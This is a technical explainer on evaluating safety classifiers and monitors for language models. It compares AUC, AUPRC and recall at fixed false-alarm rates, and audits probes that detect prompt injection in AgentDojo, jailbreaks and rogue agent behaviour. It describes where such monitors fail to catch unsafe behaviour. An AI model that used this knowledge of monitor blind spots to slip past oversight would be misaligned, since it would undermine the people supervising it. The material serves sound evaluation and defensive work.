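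A classifier with a high AUC can still have modest recall when its false positive rate is kept low. Beam illustrates the normal model by classifying people as men or women from their height alone. Women average 164.7 cm with a standard deviation of 7.1 cm, and men average 178.4 cm with a standard deviation of 7.6 cm, which gives an AUC of 0.906. A cut-off of about 181 cm would misclassify only 1% of women as men, but it would identify only 36% of the men.

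### When a higher AUC means lower recall

The conversion above fails when the two groups of scores have different spreads. Suppose harmful scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 and harmless ones still have 1. The formulas become

AUC = Φ(d/√1.25) and recall at 1% false alarms = Φ((d − 2.326)/0.5).

An AUC of 0.96 now requires d = 1.957, and the classifier catches only 23% of harmful items at a 1% false alarm rate. A classifier with equal spreads catches 50% at the same false alarm rate, even though its AUC is lower, at 0.95.

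This could happen if most harmless prompts are easy to classify but a few, such as crime fiction or questions about computer security, get very high scores. To let nearly all of these through, the threshold has to be so high that most harmful prompts score below it. At a lower threshold, the narrow spread of harmful scores helps because few of them are very low.

| False-alarm rate | Recall, equal spreads (AUC 0.95) | Recall, narrow harmful spread (AUC 0.96) |
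|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| 1% | 0.50 | 0.23 |
| 5% | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| 10% | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| 20% | 0.93 | 0.99 |

The two ROC curves cross at a false-alarm rate of about 5.6%. The classifier with the narrow spread is the better choice for an operator who can tolerate 10% false alarms, but not for one who can tolerate only 1%.

The normal model is only a convenience. When the spreads are unequal, it makes the ROC curve dip below the diagonal at one end, though in this example only at false-alarm rates below about 0.005%. *Using theoretical ROC curves for analysing machine learning binary classifiers* (2019) prefers beta distributions, which keep scores between 0 and 1, especially for analyses that need a curve without such dips. ROC curves can also cross when scores aren't normally distributed.

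Hand argues that ROC curves are likely to cross in practice. Developers often improve a classifier in small steps, so they compare classifiers with similar curves, and one of two similar curves is unlikely to be higher everywhere. He cites a 1998 study in which Provost and colleagues compared several classifiers on ten datasets, and only one dataset had a classifier that was best across the whole curve. Gains of one point are the kind of small step Hand describes, so the curves behind them probably cross unless the paper shows otherwise.

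Partial AUC measures the area under only the part of the ROC curve that matters, up to a chosen false-alarm rate. Dividing this area by that rate gives the average recall over the range. Up to a false-alarm rate of 5%, the average recall is 0.60 for the classifier with equal spreads and 0.45 for the one with the narrow spread, which reverses their ranking by full AUC. Some software rescales partial AUC so that chance scores 0.5, which turns these values into 0.80 and 0.72. A paper that reports partial AUC therefore has to give both the false-alarm limit and the scaling.

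Changing the false-alarm limit used for partial AUC can change which classifier scores higher. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) write in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* that attempts to use parts of the ROC area have not produced clear interpretations in terms of decisions. If an operator already knows the acceptable false-alarm rate, recall at that rate is a more direct way to compare classifiers. Partial AUC is more useful when the operator knows only an upper limit.

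### AUPRC

The precision-recall curve shows precision at every level of recall, and AUPRC is the area under it. A common way to calculate it is average precision, which averages the precision at each harmful item's place in the list. In the example with eight prompts, the harmful ones are in second, third and fifth place. The precisions there are 1/2, 2/3 and 3/5, which average 0.589.

A classifier that ranks at random has a precision of about π at any recall, so the chance level of AUPRC is π. An AUPRC of 0.30 is far above chance if 1% of the items are harmful, but below chance if half are. This makes AUPRC scores from different test sets hard to compare, even for the same classifier.

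The area under a precision-recall curve can also depend on how it is calculated. *The Relationship Between Precision-Recall and ROC Curves* (Davis and Goadrich, 2006) shows that joining points on the curve with straight lines makes the area too large. Between two thresholds, false alarms increase in proportion to catches, so precision falls quickly at first and then more slowly. The paper gives an extreme example with 433 positives, 56,164 negatives and a single starting point with a recall of 0.02 and a precision of 1. Straight lines give an area of 0.50, but correct interpolation gives 0.031. The error is largest when the points are far apart, so it especially affects guards that return only a few distinct scores.

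### Is AUPRC better when harm is rare?

Many papers say that AUPRC is the better metric when positives are rare. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026), a guide to metrics, gives the usual reason: the false-alarm rate is false positives divided by all negatives, so it can stay low even when there are many false positives, and AUC can then be deceptive. *VAE-Inf* (2026), a paper on classification with rare classes, argues similarly, citing a 2015 paper by Saito and Rehmsmeier.

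McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) dispute the general claim in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*. Their first theorem writes both metrics as averages over the same thresholds. Take a random harmful item and set the threshold t at its score. Then

AUC = 1 − E[FPR(t)],

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − π) × E[FPR(t) / P(score > t)],

where E is the average over harmful items and P(score > t) is the share of all items that the classifier flags at t. The only difference that depends on the classifier is this division by the share flagged. A false alarm among the first few flags lowers AUPRC a lot, while one among thousands of flags hardly matters. AUC counts both equally.

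Their second theorem applies this to single corrections. Swapping two neighbours that are ranked in the wrong order always raises AUC by the same amount, but it raises AUPRC more if their scores are higher. The eight prompts have two such mistakes, one at the top of the list (scores 0.95 and 0.90) and one lower down (0.60 and 0.55).

| | AUC | Average precision | Harmful prompts caught with no false alarms | False alarms if all three are caught |
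|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original order | 0.733 | 0.589 | 0 | 2 |
| Top mistake corrected | 0.800 | 0.756 | 1 | 2 |
| Lower mistake corrected | 0.800 | 0.639 | 0 | 1 |

Average precision rises more from correcting a mistake at the top of the ranking than from correcting one lower down. That suits an operator who can't tolerate any false alarms, but an operator who must catch every harmful prompt gains only from correcting the lower mistake. Harmful prompts are equally common for both operators, so their rarity alone isn't enough to determine which metric suits each operator.

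McDermott and colleagues recommend AUC for comparing models without a particular use in mind, and for uses where misses are much worse than false alarms. They recommend AUPRC where false alarms are worse than misses and fairness between groups is not a concern, as in choosing a few candidate drug molecules for expensive tests.

According to the paper's third theorem, if harmful items are much rarer in one group than in another, and the scores in the first group are calibrated, the single correction that raises AUPRC most will almost certainly be in the group where harm is more common. In a simulation with positive rates of 5% and 1%, choosing changes by AUPRC favoured the 5% group, and in one version the AUC of the other group fell. Choosing by AUC improved both groups. On four real datasets, results were mixed where the groups had similar positive rates, but the effect grew with the difference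 between the rates. For a safety classifier, the groups could be languages, so a team that selects models by AUPRC might neglect a language in which harmful prompts are rare.

McDermott and colleagues also searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that made the general claim. Of these, 167 cited no source for it, and 135 of the other 257 cited no paper that makes it. The most common citation was Davis and Goadrich, who argue that the precision-recall curve can be more informative than the ROC curve when classes are very unequal in size. They do not argue that the area under the precision-recall curve is the better metric for comparing models.

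Davis and Goadrich prove that, on a fixed test set, one classifier's ROC curve is at least as high as another's everywhere if and only if the same is true of their precision-recall curves. This is because at equal recall both classifiers catch the same number of harmful items, so the one with the lower false-alarm rate has fewer false alarms and therefore higher precision. AUC and AUPRC can rank two classifiers differently only if the curves cross. If a paper reports a gain in one and a loss in the other, the better choice therefore depends on the operating point.

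A ranking with a lower AUC can have a much higher AUPRC. In an example by Davis and Goadrich with 20 positives and 2,000 negatives, one ranking has an AUC of 0.813 and an AUPRC of 0.514, and another has an AUC of 0.875 and an AUPRC of 0.038. The first ranking has the higher AUPRC because it puts over half of the positives near the top, where precision is high.

Part of the common claim survives. AUPRC reflects how many flags would be wrong at the test set's prevalence, and it emphasizes the top of the list, where a classifier with a strict limit on false alarms has to work. The two normal-score classifiers show this:

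| | Equal spreads | Narrow harmful spread |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| AUPRC at 50% harmful | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| AUPRC at 1% harmful | 0.40 | 0.15 |

At 1% prevalence, the classifier with better recall at low false-alarm rates has a clearly higher AUPRC. On a balanced test set, its lead shrinks to about one point. AUPRC from a balanced benchmark therefore gives little information about performance on traffic where harm is rare. To measure that performance, researchers have to use a suitable prevalence or reweight the harmless items.

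The recommendation to use AUC when misses are costly also needs care for safety classifiers. McDermott and colleagues assume that costly misses lead to a low threshold. But an operator whose traffic is almost entirely harmless may need a high threshold even if it considers each miss very serious, because a false-alarm rate of even 5% would block too many users.

Beam instead compares how well the metrics distinguish classifiers of similar skill given the noise in a finite sample. In his simulations, AUC was generally better at this, but AUPRC was better for choosing among strong classifiers when positives were rare. That supports a narrower version of the common claim, though the result depends on his assumption that classifiers improve by simple shifts in their scores.

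### Hand's objection

Hand's main objection to AUC is that it implicitly uses different relative costs of misses and false alarms for different classifiers, although these costs depend on the application, not the classifier.

The argument begins with the best threshold for given costs. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm and the scores are calibrated, the operator should flag every item with a score above 0.1. At a score of exactly 0.1, the expected cost of letting the item pass (0.1 × 9) equals that of flagging it (0.9 × 1). Each cost ratio corresponds to a threshold in this way. An evaluator who doesn't know the costs can average the loss over many cost ratios, using the best threshold for each. If L is this average loss, Hand shows that a particular choice of weights gives

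L = 2π(1 − π)(1 − AUC).

AUC weights the possible trade-offs between misses and false alarms by the distribution of the classifier's own scores. If one classifier gives most items scores between 0.05 and 0.2, its AUC mainly reflects cases where a miss is 4 to 19 times as bad as a false alarm. If another gives mostly scores near 0.5, its AUC mainly reflects cases where the two are about equally bad. Hand says comparing their AUCs is like measuring one person's height in inches and another's in centimetres, then deciding who is taller from the numbers alone.

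His alternative, the H measure, weights cost ratios the same way for every classifier. The default weights follow a symmetric beta distribution, Beta(2,2), which gives most weight to cost ratios near one to one. *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance* (2012) proposed a default that depends on the class sizes and is asymmetric when one class is rare. Unlike AUC, the H measure depends on prevalence. Hand gives examples in which the two measures rank classifiers differently.

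Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011) replied in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*. They accept Hand's derivation but reject its assumption that the operator always uses the best threshold. Suppose instead that the operator sets the threshold at the score of a randomly chosen item, and that every balance between the two kinds of error, with cost and prevalence combined, is equally likely. The expected loss is then

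1/4 + (1 − AUC)/2,

which uses the same weights for every classifier. A perfect ranking still has a loss of 0.25 because a random threshold is often a bad one, and each point of AUC reduces the loss by 0.005. Flach and colleagues also show that the H measure is a variation on an older metric, the area under the cost curve, and consider its beta weights no less arbitrary than equal ones. *Visualization of Tradeoff in Evaluation* (2015) likewise calls Hand's distributional assumptions arbitrary.

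The reply shows that AUC can be a consistent average, but only by assuming an unrealistic operator, who sets the threshold by picking an item at random. A developer who chooses the threshold on validation data will usually do much better, even though, as Flach and colleagues rightly say, that threshold may not be the best one for new data. The dispute doesn't affect the pairwise meaning of AUC. Flach and colleagues note that this meaning doesn't depend on the classifier, and Hand's argument is about AUC as a measure of decisions. The dispute also doesn't affect which classifier is better when one ROC curve is higher everywhere, because the classifier with the higher curve has the lower loss at any cost ratio.

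Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2013) extended Hand's objection by showing that the inconsistency remains even without any mention of costs, if the classifier judges each item by its own score alone. It disappears if the operator flags a fixed share of the items, for example because human reviewers can check only 200 conversations a day. The threshold should then depend on the classifier, since it has to produce the right number of flags. But AUC treats every share, from none of the traffic to all of it, as equally likely, and Hand and Anagnostopoulos consider this assumption seldom if ever appropriate.

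Flores and colleagues make the same distinction in their guide to choosing metrics. They match AUC and AUPRC to decisions that share a limited number of flags, when that number is not yet known. They recommend scores such as the Brier score for separate decisions with an uncertain threshold. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the label (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless). By this rule, AUC suits a classifier that fills a review queue better than a guard that blocks prompts one at a time. However, the Brier score requires classifier scores that work as probabilities, and many guards don't provide them.

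## Recall at a fixed false-alarm rate and the cost of errors

Operators of a safety classifier usually know roughly how many false alarms they can tolerate. They can set the threshold to stay within that limit and measure the share of harmful items the classifier still catches. This is recall at a fixed false-alarm rate, often written TPR@FPR=1% when the rate is 1%. It describes a single operating point, as F1 does, but it doesn't change with prevalence.

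### The false-alarm budget

Most traffic is harmless, so even a low false-alarm rate affects many people. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) argues that flagging 10% of harmless queries could drive users away, and that practical systems often have to stay below 1%. Chu and colleagues report from their own deployments that false alarms can make a service much worse for users and raise maintenance costs. *Gate AI* (2026), an evaluation of a detector for attacks on language models, sets its false-alarm limit at 1% because people start to ignore or bypass the detector above roughly that rate.

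*StepShield* (2026), a benchmark for monitors of AI agents, includes a pattern-matching monitor that catches 86% of the rogue behaviour but also flags 78% of the harmless behaviour. Rogue behaviour makes up 8.1% of the test set, so only 9% of this monitor's alerts are correct. A language model prompted to act as a judge catches 95.4% of the rogue behaviour and flags 5.6% of the harmless behaviour, so 60% of its alerts are correct. But if only 0.1% of the behaviour were rogue, under 2% of the judge's alerts would be correct, and its operator would need a much stricter threshold.

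Statisticians call this approach Neyman-Pearson classification. The user sets an upper limit α on one kind of error and looks for the classifier that makes the fewest errors of the other kind (Tong, Feng and Li, 2016, *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)*). For a safety classifier, α is usually the maximum allowed false-alarm rate.

The size of a gain can depend heavily on the allowed false-alarm rate. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) uses 105 harmful requests that the monitored model had answered to compare a guard before and after fine-tuning. It sets the thresholds using harmless conversations from WildChat, a collection of real chats.

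| False-alarm rate on WildChat | 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, original guard | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| Recall, fine-tuned guard | 0.47 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Gain in points | 47 | 65 | 34 | 30 |
| False alarms on XSTest, original guard | 0.0% | 0.4% | 8.0% | 11.2% |
| False alarms on XSTest, fine-tuned guard | 0.3% | 9.4% | 32.7% | 46.1% |

The last two rows show that a false-alarm budget holds only for the kind of harmless text used to set it. When both guards have a 1% false-alarm rate on WildChat, the fine-tuned guard flags 9.4% of XSTest's harmless but dangerous-sounding questions, and the original flags 0.4%. Roughly matching the guards on XSTest instead reduces the fine-tuned guard's gain in recall from 65 points to about 19. At a stricter threshold, the fine-tuned guard flags 5.8% of the XSTest questions and has a recall of 0.81, while the original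 flags 8.0% and has a recall of 0.62.

A new version of a classifier can also have a lower AUC but much higher recall at a fixed false-alarm rate. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) compares versions of Meta's PromptGuard on a private set of English jailbreaks. From version 1 to the 86-million-parameter version 2, AUC fell from 0.987 to 0.98, but recall at a 1% false-alarm rate rose from 21.2% to 97.5%.

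This 76-point gain exists only at very low false-alarm rates. An AUC of 0.987 leaves an area of 0.013 above the ROC curve, and version 1's low recall below a 1% false-alarm rate accounts for about 0.008 of it. The remaining area is so small that version 1 must have caught at least 86% of the jailbreaks at a 5% false-alarm rate, so version 2 can be ahead by at most 14 points at that rate.

*PSA*, a forum post about classifiers that detect misaligned behaviour in AI models, recommends reporting recall at false-alarm rates of 0.1%, 1% and 5%. It also recommends plotting the ROC curve on logarithmic scales so that the low rates are visible.

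### Choosing the threshold without the test set

The threshold for a false-alarm budget, like one tuned for F1, has to come from separate calibration data, because an operator doesn't have labels for future traffic. A fair test keeps this threshold fixed and reports both the recall and the false-alarm rate on the test set, since the false-alarm rate may be well above or below the budget.

*Gate AI* describes one way to do this. The developers train on part of their data, score the rest, and rotate until every item has a score from a model that did not train on it. They choose the threshold settings that give the highest F1 with at most 1% false alarms, and use the same settings on every dataset. They also calculate the threshold each data source would need on its own. If these thresholds differ widely, a single threshold will exceed the 1% limit on some sources.

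The rates must come from counting the classifier's actual decisions. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) examines the public code behind published results for text-similarity guardrails. When a threshold was missing from the ROC curve's listed points, the code estimated the rates by drawing a straight line between neighbouring points. Direct counting changed the false-alarm rate in 19 of 21 configurations. In the worst example given, the reported false-alarm rate for a classifier with a single cut-off was 50.0%, but the classifier had flagged only 23 of 1,500 harmless items, or 1.5%.

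### One million requests a day

Suppose a service receives one million requests a day, of which 1,000 (0.1%) are harmful and 999,000 are harmless. The operator replaces a classifier whose AUC is 0.95 with one whose AUC is 0.96. Both have normally distributed scores with equal spread, as in the previous section.

| | Harmful requests caught | False alarms | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
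| AUC 0.95, 1% false alarms | 500 | 9,990 | 4.8% |
| AUC 0.96, 1% false alarms | 559 | 9,990 | 5.3% |
| AUC 0.96, recall kept at 0.50 | 500 | 6,640 | 7.0% |

If the operator keeps the false-alarm rate at 1%, the new classifier catches about 60 more harmful requests a day. If the operator keeps recall at 0.50 instead, the false-alarm rate falls from 1% to 0.66%, which removes about 3,350 of the 9,990 false alarms. Either way, one point of AUC brings a real benefit, though at least 93% of the flags are still wrong.

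At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, each classifier would raise 999 false alarms a day. The old one would catch about 222 harmful requests and the new one about 269, so the same one-point gain in AUC would mean 47 more catches a day.

### Expected cost

An operator who can put a price on both kinds of error doesn't need a fixed budget. Let c_miss be the cost of one missed harmful request and c_alarm the cost of one false alarm. The expected cost per request is

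π·c_miss·(1 − TPR) + (1 − π)·c_alarm·FPR.

*Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) recommends measuring the two error rates on the unmodified test set, then setting π to the prevalence expected in practice. A benchmark with 50% harmful prompts can therefore still be used to estimate the cost for traffic in which 0.1% of prompts are harmful. *Is F1 Score Suboptimal for Cybersecurity Models?* (2024) proposes replacing F1 with a score of this kind, with the ratio c_miss/c_alarm stated explicitly. Kramár and colleagues also compare their Gemini probes by a weighted error.

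Suppose classifier 2 has both higher recall and a higher false-alarm rate than classifier 1. It has the lower expected cost if

c_miss/c_alarm > (1 − π)/π × (FPR₂ − FPR₁)/(TPR₂ − TPR₁).

Classifiers B and C from the section on F1 have nearly the same F1 on a balanced test set. B has a recall of 0.84 and a false-alarm rate of 0.10, and C has 0.80 and 0.05. On that test set, B is the better choice if a miss is more than 1.25 times as bad as a false alarm. In a million requests at 0.1% prevalence, B catches 40 more harmful requests than C but raises 49,950 more false alarms, so it is the better choice only if a miss is more than about 1,249 times as bad.

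The table gives the daily cost for one million requests, with the cost of a false alarm as the unit.

| Cost of a miss | Flag nothing | C | B | Flag everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10,000 | 51,950 | 101,500 | 999,000 |
| 100 | 100,000 | 69,950 | 115,900 | 999,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 249,950 | 259,900 | 999,000 |
| 5,000 | 5,000,000 | 1,049,950 | 899,900 | 999,000 |

At these thresholds, the operator would do better with neither classifier when a miss costs 10, and C costs more than flagging every request when a miss costs 5,000. Both classifiers might do better if the operator adjusted their thresholds to suit the costs.

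Choosing a false-alarm budget also implies a judgment about how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. For the classifier with an AUC of 0.95 in the million-request example, a 1% budget is best if a miss is about 67 times as bad as a false alarm, and a 0.1% budget is best if it is only about 11 times as bad. Operators who think a miss is worse than these ratios imply have reason to allow more false alarms or look for a better classifier. Many will still prefer to set a budget, because it is easier to measure how many flags their reviewers can handle than to estimate the harm from a missed attack.

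### Steps, conversations and tasks

A false-alarm rate needs a unit. An agent may take dozens of steps to finish a task, and one false alarm may be enough to stop it. If a monitor flags each harmless step with probability p, independently of the others, the probability of at least one false alarm in n steps is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, calculates the false-alarm rate per task when the rate per step is p = 5%. It is 22.6% with 5 steps, 40.1% with 10 and 64.2% with 20. To keep the rate per task at 5% over 10 independent steps, the rate per step would have to be about 0.5%.

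False alarms in the same task are rarely independent, because an unusual but harmless task may set off the monitor at every step. Without assuming independence, a 5% false-alarm rate per step could mean that anywhere from 5% to 50% of harmless 10-step tasks have at least one false alarm. Testing more steps doesn't narrow this range, so researchers have to group the steps by task and count the harmless tasks with at least one alarm.

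A chatbot user who sends 20 harmless requests a day through a guard with a 1% false-alarm rate has an 18% chance of at least one false alarm each day, if the errors are independent.

### How many harmless items a threshold needs

A threshold that gives 5% false alarms on the calibration data often gives more on new data. Tong and colleagues simulated 1,000 datasets of 1,000 items each and, for each one, chose the lowest threshold that gave at most 5% false alarms. Only about half of these thresholds had an actual false-alarm rate below 5%. Five-fold cross-validation, which averages the rate over five parts of the data, did no better.

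Their solution is to set the threshold high enough that it probably stays within the budget. Suppose the operator has the scores of n independent harmless items that played no part in training, and uses the highest as the threshold. Let q be the score that exactly 5% of all harmless items exceed. The true false-alarm rate is above 5% only if the threshold is below q, which means that all n scores fell below q. Each does so with probability 0.95, so this happens with probability 0.95ⁿ. To have 95% confidence in the threshold, the operator needs 0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05, or

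n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 = 58.4.

The minimum is therefore 59 items. For a 1% budget, 0.99 replaces 0.95, and the formula gives ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.1, so the minimum is 299 items.

| False-alarm budget | Harmless items needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

These are the minimums for having any certified threshold. Recall at that threshold may be poor, because the classifier flags only items that score above every harmless one in the sample. More data allows a lower threshold. For a 5% budget, Gao could use the second-highest of 100 harmless scores as the threshold in one setting and the twelfth-highest of 372 in another.

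The items also have to be independent and come from the same kind of traffic as future items. Ten steps from one task count as one item if the operator wants to limit false alarms per task.

### Gao's audit of activation probes

Gao applied these rules to activation probes in four settings. In the first, the benchmark *Models Under Pressure*, the monitor detects whether an input describes a high-stakes situation. In the second, LASR, it predicts whether a small Llama model will refuse a request. In the third, the benchmark AgentDojo, text returned by a tool contains malicious instructions, and the monitor predicts whether the agent will follow them. In the fourth, ST-WebAgentBench, it predicts whether a browser agent will fail at its task.

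Each setting has a monitor that uses visible information such as the text, a probe that uses activations, and a monitor that combines both. Gao set certified thresholds for false-alarm budgets of 5% and 10% and required a recall of at least 0.80 at both. The table lists each recall, followed in brackets by the false-alarm rate measured on the test set.

| Setting | Monitor | AUC | Recall, 5% budget | Recall, 10% budget |
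|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes inputs | Visible | 0.940 | 0.378 (0.3%) | 0.666 (5.0%) |
| | Activations | 0.945 | 0.500 (1.0%) | 0.646 (2.0%) |
| | Combined | 0.957 | 0.642 (0.7%) | 0.742 (2.3%) |
| Refusals (LASR) | Visible | 0.899 | 0.613 (4.7%) | 0.741 (11.8%) |
| | Activations | 0.934 | 0.719 (1.8%) | 0.778 (8.7%) |
| | Combined | 0.935 | 0.719 (2.4%) | 0.782 (9.1%) |
| AgentDojo | Visible | 0.786 | 0.053 (2.7%) | 0.579 (20.0%) |
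| | Activations | 0.803 | 0.053 (0.0%) | 0.526 (18.7%) |
| | Combined | 0.799 | 0.026 (0.0%) | 0.579 (20.0%) |

In the first two settings, the combined monitors have AUCs of 0.957 and 0.935 but recalls of only 0.642 and 0.719 at the 5% budget, partly because the thresholds were set cautiously. With only 69 harmless inputs for calibration, the high-stakes monitor's threshold had to be set at the highest harmless score, and its false-alarm rate on the test set was 0.7%. Given the monitor's AUC, the equal-spread normal model would predict a recall of about 0.48 at that rate, lower than the observed 0.642. A larger calibration set would probably have allowed a lower threshold and higher recall.

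Adding activations helped much more at the strict 5% false-alarm budget than the AUCs suggest. On high-stakes inputs, the combined monitor's AUC is 1.8 points higher than the visible monitor's, but its recall at the 5% budget is 26 points higher (95% interval: 15 to 43 points). At the 10% budget, the gain is 8 points, and the interval includes zero. For refusals, recall rises by 11 points at the 5% budget and 4 points at the 10% budget. Some of the refusal test requests also appear in the training data, but on the 762 that don't, the gains are still 8 and 3 points.

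The results on AgentDojo were worse. Gao ran ten attempts at each case and counted a false alarm if the monitor flagged any safe attempt, and a catch if it flagged any unsafe one. At the 10% budget, the probe's certified upper limit on its false-alarm rate was 8.9%, but it raised false alarms on 14 of 75 cases, or 18.7%. If the calibration and test cases were alike, the chance of 14 or more false alarms would be about 0.2%, so the two sets probably differed. The false-alarm rate also varied by kind of task. At the 5% budget, the visible monitor's rate was 2.7% overall but 14.3% on tasks that used the messaging service Slack.

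A second AgentDojo probe, which averages activations over the whole request, has an AUC of 0.922, but at the 5% budget it caught none of the 38 cases with an unsafe attempt. The AUC is for single attempts and the recall is for cases of up to ten attempts, so the two numbers are for slightly different tasks. Gao also labels the test as having insufficient support because the plan required at least 40 cases with an unsafe attempt. With one attempt per case and a new threshold, the visible monitor caught 5 of 14 unsafe cases at the same budget, compared with 2 of 38 with up to ten attempts.

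The browser setting has no recall figures. Its probe has an AUC of 0.874, but calibrating a threshold for even a 10% false-alarm limit requires 29 independent harmless tasks, and only 23 were available. Gao therefore set no threshold, and does not count the resulting absence of false alarms as a success.

In an exploratory test on refusals, Gao trained a probe to maximize partial AUC up to 10% false alarms. Full AUC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% limit recall rose from 0.778 to 0.811 and the false-alarm rate fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. The new probe was therefore better for an operator who accepts up to 10% false alarms, despite its lower AUC. But the result gives little support for the training method, because Gao had already seen the test results before trying it and a similar attempt for a 5% limit lowered recall from 0.719 to 0.574.

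None of the four settings met all of Gao's requirements for a working alarm. They aren't a random sample of uses for probes, so they can't show how often probes fail in practice.

### Reasoning before the verdict

Some guard models, such as GuardReasoner, write out their reasoning before they give a verdict. Chegini and colleagues tested whether this helps when the false-alarm rate must be low. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on GuardReasoner's training data and ran it with and without reasoning on nine safety test sets. In both modes, they used the probability of the word "Unsafe" in the final verdict as the score.

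| Average over the test sets | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at the default threshold | 80.6% | 76.9% |
| AUC | 0.855 | 0.884 |
| Recall at 5% false alarms | 46.0% | 62.6% |
| Recall at 1% false alarms | 13.8% | 40.0% |
| Recall at 0.1% false alarms | 3.7% | 19.8% |

Reasoning raised accuracy by 3.7 points but cut recall at a 1% false-alarm rate by about two thirds. The accuracy figure comes from a threshold at which the reasoning guard flags 15.3% of harmless texts, far above 1%.

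Chegini and colleagues attribute the loss to overconfidence. Reasoning pushes most scores close to 0 or 1, including many of the wrong ones. In one example, the model gave a harmless prompt a 9% probability of being unsafe at the start of its reasoning and 99% at the end. A few harmless texts with scores like this force the threshold so high that most harmful texts fall below it. Without reasoning, the wrong scores are less extreme, so a high threshold excludes them more easily.

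The effect of reasoning on recall varies a lot between models. On the same safety sets and without fine-tuning, reasoning lowered recall at a 1% false-alarm rate from 31.7% to 8.1% for QwQ-32B, a model built for reasoning. It lowered Qwen2.5-14B's recall only slightly, from 32.6% to 30.4%, and raised its accuracy by 2.5 points. But it lowered DeepSeek-R1's accuracy from 81.9% to 80.2%.

Reasoning lowered the fine-tuned safety guard's AUC as well as its recall, so comparing AUCs would have led to the right conclusion. It would have been misleading in a second task, detecting answers that a source text doesn't support, where reasoning raised QwQ-32B's average AUC from 0.889 to 0.921 but lowered recall at a 1% false-alarm rate from 51.8% to 39.2%. On one test set in that task, CovidQA, reasoning instead raised recall from 26.6% to 70.6%. The reasoning model made few false alarms on that set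 even at its default threshold.

Averaging the scores from both modes gave a recall of 79.2% on CovidQA. On the safety sets, averaging helped some models but not others. For Qwen2.5-32B, recall at a 1% false-alarm rate was 33.0% with the average and 36.1% without reasoning. An operator who uses the average also has to pay for both runs.

Recall at a fixed false-alarm rate also depends on how the guard's score is produced. Without reasoning, QwQ-32B's average recall at 1% false alarms was 10.0% when Chegini and colleagues prompted it to output its confidence as a number from 0 to 100, compared with 30.6% when they used token probabilities. The two methods ranked texts in a similar order, but so many texts received the same confidence number that no threshold brought the false-alarm rate close to 1% without missing most of the harmful texts.

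The paper does not describe a separate calibration set for these thresholds. Its recalls are therefore what an operator could have achieved by using the test labels to choose the threshold. In practice, recall or the false-alarm rate would probably be somewhat worse in both modes.

### The objection that the measure is noisy

Recall at a very low false-alarm rate depends on the few harmless items that score highest. AegisSafetyTest has fewer than 130 harmless prompts, so a 1% limit allows one false alarm and a 0.1% limit allows none. A single wrong label among the top-scoring prompts could change the measured recall considerably. AUC is more stable because it uses every pair of harmful and harmless items.

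Sampling noise in the false-alarm rate can easily change recall by more than the gain under test. With 368 harmless items, a measured false-alarm rate of 1% has a standard error of about 0.5 percentage points. For the classifier with an AUC of 0.95, recall is 0.40 at a false-alarm rate of 0.5% and 0.56 at 1.5%, a difference of 16 points. Raising its AUC by one point would increase its recall at 1% false alarms by only 6 points.

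Recall is also more uncertain when there are few harmful items. For the AgentDojo monitors that caught 2 of 38 unsafe cases, Gao gives a 95% interval for recall of 0.6% to 17.8%. That interval is too wide to rank monitors that differ by one or two catches, but even its upper end is far below the required 80%.

AUC can be estimated more precisely than recall at a fixed false-alarm rate, but it is a poor substitute for an operator with a strict false-alarm limit, because rates below 1% contribute at most 0.01 to it. Adding harmless test items is a better way to gain precision, and it is usually easy because ordinary traffic contains so many. With 10,000 harmless items, the standard error of a 1% false-alarm rate falls to 0.1 percentage points, and the corresponding range of recall in the example narrows to between 0.48 and 0.51. If 0.1% of the traffic is harmful, unlabelled samples are good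 enough for a 1% limit. At a 0.1% limit, harmful requests could account for most of the flags, so someone would have to check the top-scoring items by hand.

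## How the test set and its labels change a gain

More test items make a measured gain more precise, but the gain still applies only to prompts like those in the test set. Two classifiers with equal scores on one test set can be almost 30 points apart on another, and sometimes their order reverses. When the metric is F1, part of this is because the share of harmful items differs between test sets. The rest depends on whether the classifiers trained on similar data, which policy the labels follow, how a paper averages its benchmarks, and how many labels are wrong.

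### Familiar and unfamiliar data

A classifier usually does best on prompts from the collections that supplied its training data. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) measured how much this raises the scores of activation probes that detect malicious prompts, using 105,000 prompts from 18 public datasets. Of these prompts, 47% were malicious, including jailbreaks, requests for harmful content and prompt injections, which are instructions an attacker hides in an email or web page for a model to follow.

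The usual test is five-fold cross-validation. The researcher trains on four fifths of the shuffled prompts, tests on the rest, and repeats this until every fifth has been tested. A probe on the final layer of Llama 3.1 8B had an AUC of 0.996 in this test. In leave-one-dataset-out testing, the researcher trains on all datasets but one, tests on the one left out, and repeats this for each dataset. With the scores from all rounds pooled, the probe's AUC fell to 0.912. The share of pairs in the wrong order rose 22-fold, from 0.4% to 8.8%.

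| Monitored model | AUC, cross-validation | AUC, leave-one-dataset-out | Reported gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
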